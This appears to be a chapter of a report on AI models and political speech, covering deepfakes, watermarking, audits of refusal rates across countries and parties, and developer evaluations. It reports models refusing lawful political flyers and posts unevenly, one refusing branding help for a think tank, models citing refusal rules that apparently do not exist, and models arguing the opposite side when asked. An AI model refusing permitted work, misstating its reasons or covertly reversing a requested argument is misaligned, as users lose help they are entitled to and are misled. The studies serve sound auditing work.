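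After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republicans had suffered losses up and down the ballot. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race. Still, election results are as weak a test of AI pictures as they are of AI text. Paxton's campaign may have attacked Talarico so often because he was already popular.

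Fakes can also do harm without changing votes. An expert quoted by PolitiFact warned that candidates would spend more of their time answering false stories. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, described the worry that voters would start to doubt real footage. A senator filmed taking a bribe could then dismiss the film as AI. Every convincing forgery makes that excuse a little more plausible, even one that people quickly expose.

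### Refusals, labels and hidden marks

Developers can also mark pictures instead of refusing to make them. OpenAI uses the C2PA standard to attach a signed record of a picture's origin to the file, but the record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot. It also uses Google DeepMind's SynthID to hide a watermark in the picture itself, which can survive screenshots and other changes. OpenAI has previewed a public tool that checks pictures for both marks.

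These marks help a journalist who wants to know where a picture came from, but they do less for a voter who glances at it on a phone and doesn't check. That voter will see a visible label unless someone has cropped it out. But the label shows only that AI was involved, which is equally true of a candidate's retouched portrait and a picture of a bribe that never happened. If most campaign pictures carry the same label, voters may stop noticing it.

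Hidden marks are worth adding to everything a model draws. They hardly burden users, and unlike an imprint, they need not reveal who ordered the picture, so satirists can stay anonymous. Visible labels suit realistic pictures that would do little harm if the label were removed, such as the portrait.

Neither is an adequate substitute for refusing request 6. The user wants that picture because viewers will take it for a photograph, and an honest label would prevent that only until someone removed it. An honest critic of the senator loses very little if the model refuses, since the cartoon makes the same accusation.

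A determined campaign can still make the picture with a downloadable model that adds no marks. The senator can't use OpenAI's tool to show that the picture is fake, because the tool gives the same result for an unmarked forgery as for a genuine photograph.

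## What refusals do in practice, and whether they are even-handed

A rule that allows cartoons and forbids forged photographs is fair only if the model applies it to every senator. OpenAI has accepted a standard of this kind in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which opens with "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction."

Regulators compared similar customers to check that telephone companies treated people equally, and researchers can check a model in much the same way. They write a request, change only the politician, party or country in it, send each version several times and compare how often the model refuses. If the rates differ, the developer should be able to justify the difference.

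How often a model refuses only one side is a better measure of fairness than its overall refusal rate. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B each refused outright a little over a fifth of the time, but GPT-OSS-120B refused only one side in 3.8% of pairs, compared with 18% for Qwen3.5-122B. A user would have to try both sides to notice this bias.

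Overall refusal rates still matter because a user's chance of getting help depends heavily on which model she uses. *PowerBench* (2026) found that 24 models' average refusal rates for requests that could shift power ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%.

### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two prompts asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to protest against a leader. Of the other two, one asked the model to justify violence against an authority, and one asked for a satirical poem that depicted or endorsed such violence.

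The Board chose five places that actively punish some criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place, it picked four targets, including a named leader and the government as a whole. It sent every prompt five times, for a total of 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response.

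The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The other prompts showed no such gap. For both groups, the models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time and refused more than 90% of the violent requests. This suggests that they refused more often when asked to help criticise the people in charge in places like Thailand or China, not whenever a question was about those places. Most refused more often still if the criticism was for a protest.

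The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Gemini 3 Pro refused less often than GPT-5.2 but did worse by the carrier's standard of equal treatment. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash show that a developer can avoid both refusing everyone equally and refusing some people unfairly.

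The danger to the user, which came up in several refusals, is a weak justification for the gap. Thailand does enforce its law against insulting the king, but the requests came from an Australian internet address, and the flyers would have been lawful in Australia. Even for a user in Bangkok, a warning would be better than a refusal, because someone planning to protest against the king probably understands the risk better than the model does.

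Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The anomaly was largest in Anthropic's two models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Lai Ching-te, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers. No Taiwanese law explains those refusals. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive. If so, some of the refusals about restrictive countries may also come from general caution about sensitive topics rather than compliance with those countries' laws.

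The Board could not establish the cause, but one possibility is the text that models learn from. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a separate study, published in *Nature*, of how state-influenced text affects American models. ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that this depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

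The Board's test has other limits. It used only English prompts. The Board tested the underlying models with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so a consumer chatbot might behave differently. Two prompts are a small sample of political criticism, and the results apply only to the versions tested. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and made one of the models, though it had no role in the research.

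A more tightly controlled experiment on some newer models found a similar gap. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four American-developed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 22.9% of the requests when the cities were Chinese and none when they were in a foreign democracy. Across all the settings, these models refused 15% of requests that involved organising people but 0.5% of those that only expressed an opinion. This is a poor place to draw the line, because organising includes activities as mild as petitions.

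### Contested opinions and posts for the wrong side

Models also sometimes refuse to write posts that people might publish at home. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models 64 prompts each on lawful but disputed views, on topics including reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. Twenty-four prompts asked for the arguments for a position, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one.

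Every model from an American or European company supplied all the arguments. Grok 4 also wrote all the posts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 85%, GPT-5 68% and Claude Sonnet 4 58%. A user could get the arguments from Claude and turn them into a post herself, which suggests that many of these refusals slowed her down without keeping any argument out of the debate.

The models had become much more willing to write the posts since the think tank's first test in February 2024, when Anthropic's model wrote none of them and Google's wrote a third. The comparison is rough because the researchers added prompts after the first test. They also chose the topics and sent each prompt only once, so a request that a model would usually fulfill could be recorded as refused.

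In a companion chapter, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University tested whether models argue the side they are asked to argue, since a failure to do so is harder to notice than a refusal. They turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions and asked four models to answer each one both ways, then to write a social media post for each answer. No model refused. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time. GPT-4o did this most often on free speech, where it tended to defend the principle when asked to argue against it. The software used to classify the posts was right about 89% of the time, so some of these reversals may be classification errors. Most are probably real, since the same software classified only 3% of Gemini's "no" posts as reversed.

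An audit that counted only explicit refusals would have given all four models a perfect score. Reversals are arguably worse than refusals, because a hurried user may post the text without noticing that it argues for the other side.

It is harder to tell whether a model refuses a request for being political or for being harmful. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate the two with 3,600 prompts based on censored tweets and on topics sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. GPT-4o refused 37% of them. In place of each prompt, the researchers then asked only whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. GPT-4o still refused 7% of the time. They classed such refusals as censorship, since agreeing to discuss a topic can hardly do harm.

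That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't work in reverse. A model that refused every leaflet against the mayor might still answer questions about her, so its refusals were not necessarily about safety. Yadav and colleagues found that the seven models refused most often about China and Russia and least often about the United States and France, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that refusals do not differ across countries. Their results instead show that a model that is strict about one country tends to be strict about the others.

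### What a developer's own tests can show

In April 2026 Anthropic published results from tests using 600 election prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, Opus scored 94% and Sonnet 90%.

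These results are good evidence that the models can distinguish a stump speech from a hoax, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If a model wrongly refuses none of 300 legitimate requests, its true error rate on similar requests could be as high as about 1% (a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of trials). That limit doesn't extend to different kinds of requests, so a test of American campaign material would not reveal a reluctance to criticise the king of Thailand.

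A more basic limit is that Anthropic decides what counts as appropriate. Under its 2024 policy, which banned campaign work altogether, a model that refused to write a speech for any candidate would have earned a perfect score. The test measures whether the model follows the developer's rule, so a perfect score doesn't show that the rule is good.

Anthropic measures even-handedness separately, by comparing how fully a model engages with opposing political views. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and the prompts, so outsiders can repeat the test and try harder ones.

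*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Anthropic's prompts and on its own measure of whether a model frames paired topics alike. On Anthropic's prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91% and Grok 4.3 53%. On the paper's own measure, GPT-5.5 scored 38% and Gemini about 41%. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a careful critique of some practices instead. Given the same request about Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms.

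The stricter scores are also open to question, because another AI model graded the answers and each pair assumes that its two subjects deserve the same treatment, which people will dispute for socialism and capitalism or for Obama and Reagan. But the same model's scores differ so much that "90% even-handed" means little unless the reader knows what the test counts. Anthropic's prompts also reward a model for declining both sides of an unacceptable request, so someone has to judge which requests are unacceptable. Phan and colleagues also found that Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness made Claude's framing more balanced but its answers less helpful, by roughly the same amount.

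The evidence on OpenAI's rule against political manipulation is weaker. GPT-4.1 scored below average on this rule in *SpecEval*, but the score is based on only about 20 prompts. The judges were AI models, and they sometimes applied rules too literally. For example, they marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule on emergencies called for only generic advice. They may also have counted honest campaign help as manipulation, since OpenAI's rule leaves the meaning of that word unclear.

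OpenAI's later results are better overall. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report 72% compliance for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But they test 225 points in the Model Spec with 596 prompts, an average of fewer than three each, and give no separate figure for political manipulation. If a model follows the rule on political manipulation only most of the time, whether a campaign gets a targeted message may depend on how it words the request.

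### A neutral rule with unequal effects

A model could pass every paired test and still help one side more than the other. OpenAI's limit on scaled messaging, for example, applies equally to every campaign. Suppose two campaigns in a city election each receive 2,000 text messages from voters with questions about a rent cap. If a staff member paid $25 an hour takes six minutes to answer each message, a reply costs $2.50. If a model could draft each reply for two cents and staff spent 30 seconds checking it, a reply would cost about 23 cents.

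If a campaign has *N* questions to answer and a budget *B* for replies that cost *c* each, it can answer *N* or *B* / *c* of them, whichever is smaller.

| | Larger campaign, with $10,000 for replies | Smaller campaign, with $500 for replies |
|---|---|---|
| Model allowed | 2,000 replies, costing about $460 | 2,000 replies, costing about $460 |
| Model forbidden | 2,000 replies, costing $5,000 | 200 replies, costing $500 |

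Under the rule, the larger campaign spends about $4,500 more and loses no voters, while the smaller one sends 1,800 fewer replies. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the smaller campaign being short of staff time. The rule matters much less if that campaign has plenty of volunteers, or if nobody writes in because nobody has heard of its candidate. Lifting the rule would also free $4,500 for the larger campaign to spend on advertising.

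Refusals can affect groups unequally even when no rule mentions those groups. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions. When the prompts included more context, Grok refused 50% to 73% of them in French but 22% to 27% in German. xAI presumably did not intend to give French speakers fewer answers.

A rule can be justified even if it affects one side more than the other. A ban on comments from invented residents restricts only whichever side invents them, and that side has no fair grounds to object. But the unequal effect is still a drawback, so the developer needs a reason strong enough to justify it, such as preventing deception. OpenAI limits scaled messaging to give society more time to adapt. That is a weaker reason, and it gets weaker the longer the limit lasts and the more it favours campaigns that can pay people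 to do the work instead.

### Checking a complaint of partisan refusal

In June 2026, The Blaze published a column by Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank known for disputing mainstream climate science. Kendal reported that a colleague had asked Claude how to add more of the Institute's branding to a website about its climate conferences. Claude reportedly refused because this would make "climate misinformation more polished and persuasive". Kendal compared Anthropic to a power company that cut off a newspaper over its editorials.

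If the exchange happened as he describes, Claude was wrong to refuse. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbade false or misleading information about science, which might cover some of the site's claims but is unlikely to cover its logo. More branding would have shown visitors who was behind the site, which is the purpose of an imprint. The reason Claude gave would justify refusing almost any help to an organisation whose views it considered false, so Claude seems to have objected to the customer more than to the message.

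But one exchange, reported by an employee of the organisation concerned, does not show that Claude treats conservatives worse. Kendal did not name the version of Claude or reproduce the earlier conversation, which might have affected the answer. He also did not say whether his colleague took up Claude's offer to reconsider if it had misread the situation.

Anyone with access to the same version could easily check the claim by sending the original request 20 times in fresh conversations, then sending the same request 20 times on behalf of an environmental group that scientists have criticised for exaggerating. If Claude refused the Institute 12 times and the other group once, Kendal would have a strong case. If it refused each of them once, his colleague was probably unlucky. If it refused both 12 times, Claude would be even-handed but far too restrictive. The same check would work for a complaint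 from a left-wing group, and a developer that received either complaint should run it and publish the result.

### What a user is owed when a model refuses

A model that refuses a request should give the user the true reason, but the models the Oversight Board tested sometimes cited rules that, as far as the Board could tell, did not exist. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan, for example, it once claimed that the restriction "applies to any political figure, regardless of country".

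One response is to say as little as possible. The version of the Model Spec that *SpecEval* tested called for most refusals to be about a sentence long, with a brief apology and no commentary. That avoids preaching and invented policies, but the user doesn't learn what to change or whether to try another company.

A better policy would let a model refuse a political request only if it can cite a published rule that covers the request, and otherwise require it to do the work. Under this policy, Claude would have had to write the flyer against Erdoğan. When a filter blocks an answer, the developer's software can identify the filter and attach the right rule without input from the model. Developers can't foresee every abuse, but a general rule against deceiving people about who is speaking would cover most new ones. Explaining refusals does teach cheats a little about what to hide, but the rules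 are public anyway.

Some reasons for refusing come from governments. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced a refusal, and to name the country and the restriction. OpenAI has promised to be open about significant changes it makes to its models' behaviour because of local laws. The Board's idea is workable, since Meta, on the Board's advice, already tells users when it removes a post at a government's request.

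The model should also do whatever part of the job is acceptable. For the man who wants a letter playing on his neighbour's insecurities, it can write one that argues honestly against the mayor. But it has to say what it left out. Otherwise partial help becomes a less obvious version of the reversed posts that Greene and Shapiro found, and the user may mistake a weak leaflet for the best case for his side.

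Whether a model refuses a political request currently depends partly on chance. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three of the five flyers that the Board requested against Japan's prime minister and refused two. A user who took the first refusal as final would have gone without a flyer that a second attempt might have produced. Developers could reduce this inconsistency by testing models before release with repeated political requests, swapping the names and parties, and publishing the refusal rates for each side.

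Finally, users need a way to appeal. A slow appeal is useless for a single leaflet, because the election may be over before anyone reviews the case. A button could send the request and the text of the rule to a second model, which would take seconds to review them and would catch some mistaken refusals. Human reviewers could then sample the disputed cases and correct the model for later users. A campaign whose whole account is closed loses much more than one leaflet, so in the weeks before a vote it should be able to reach a person within a day or two.
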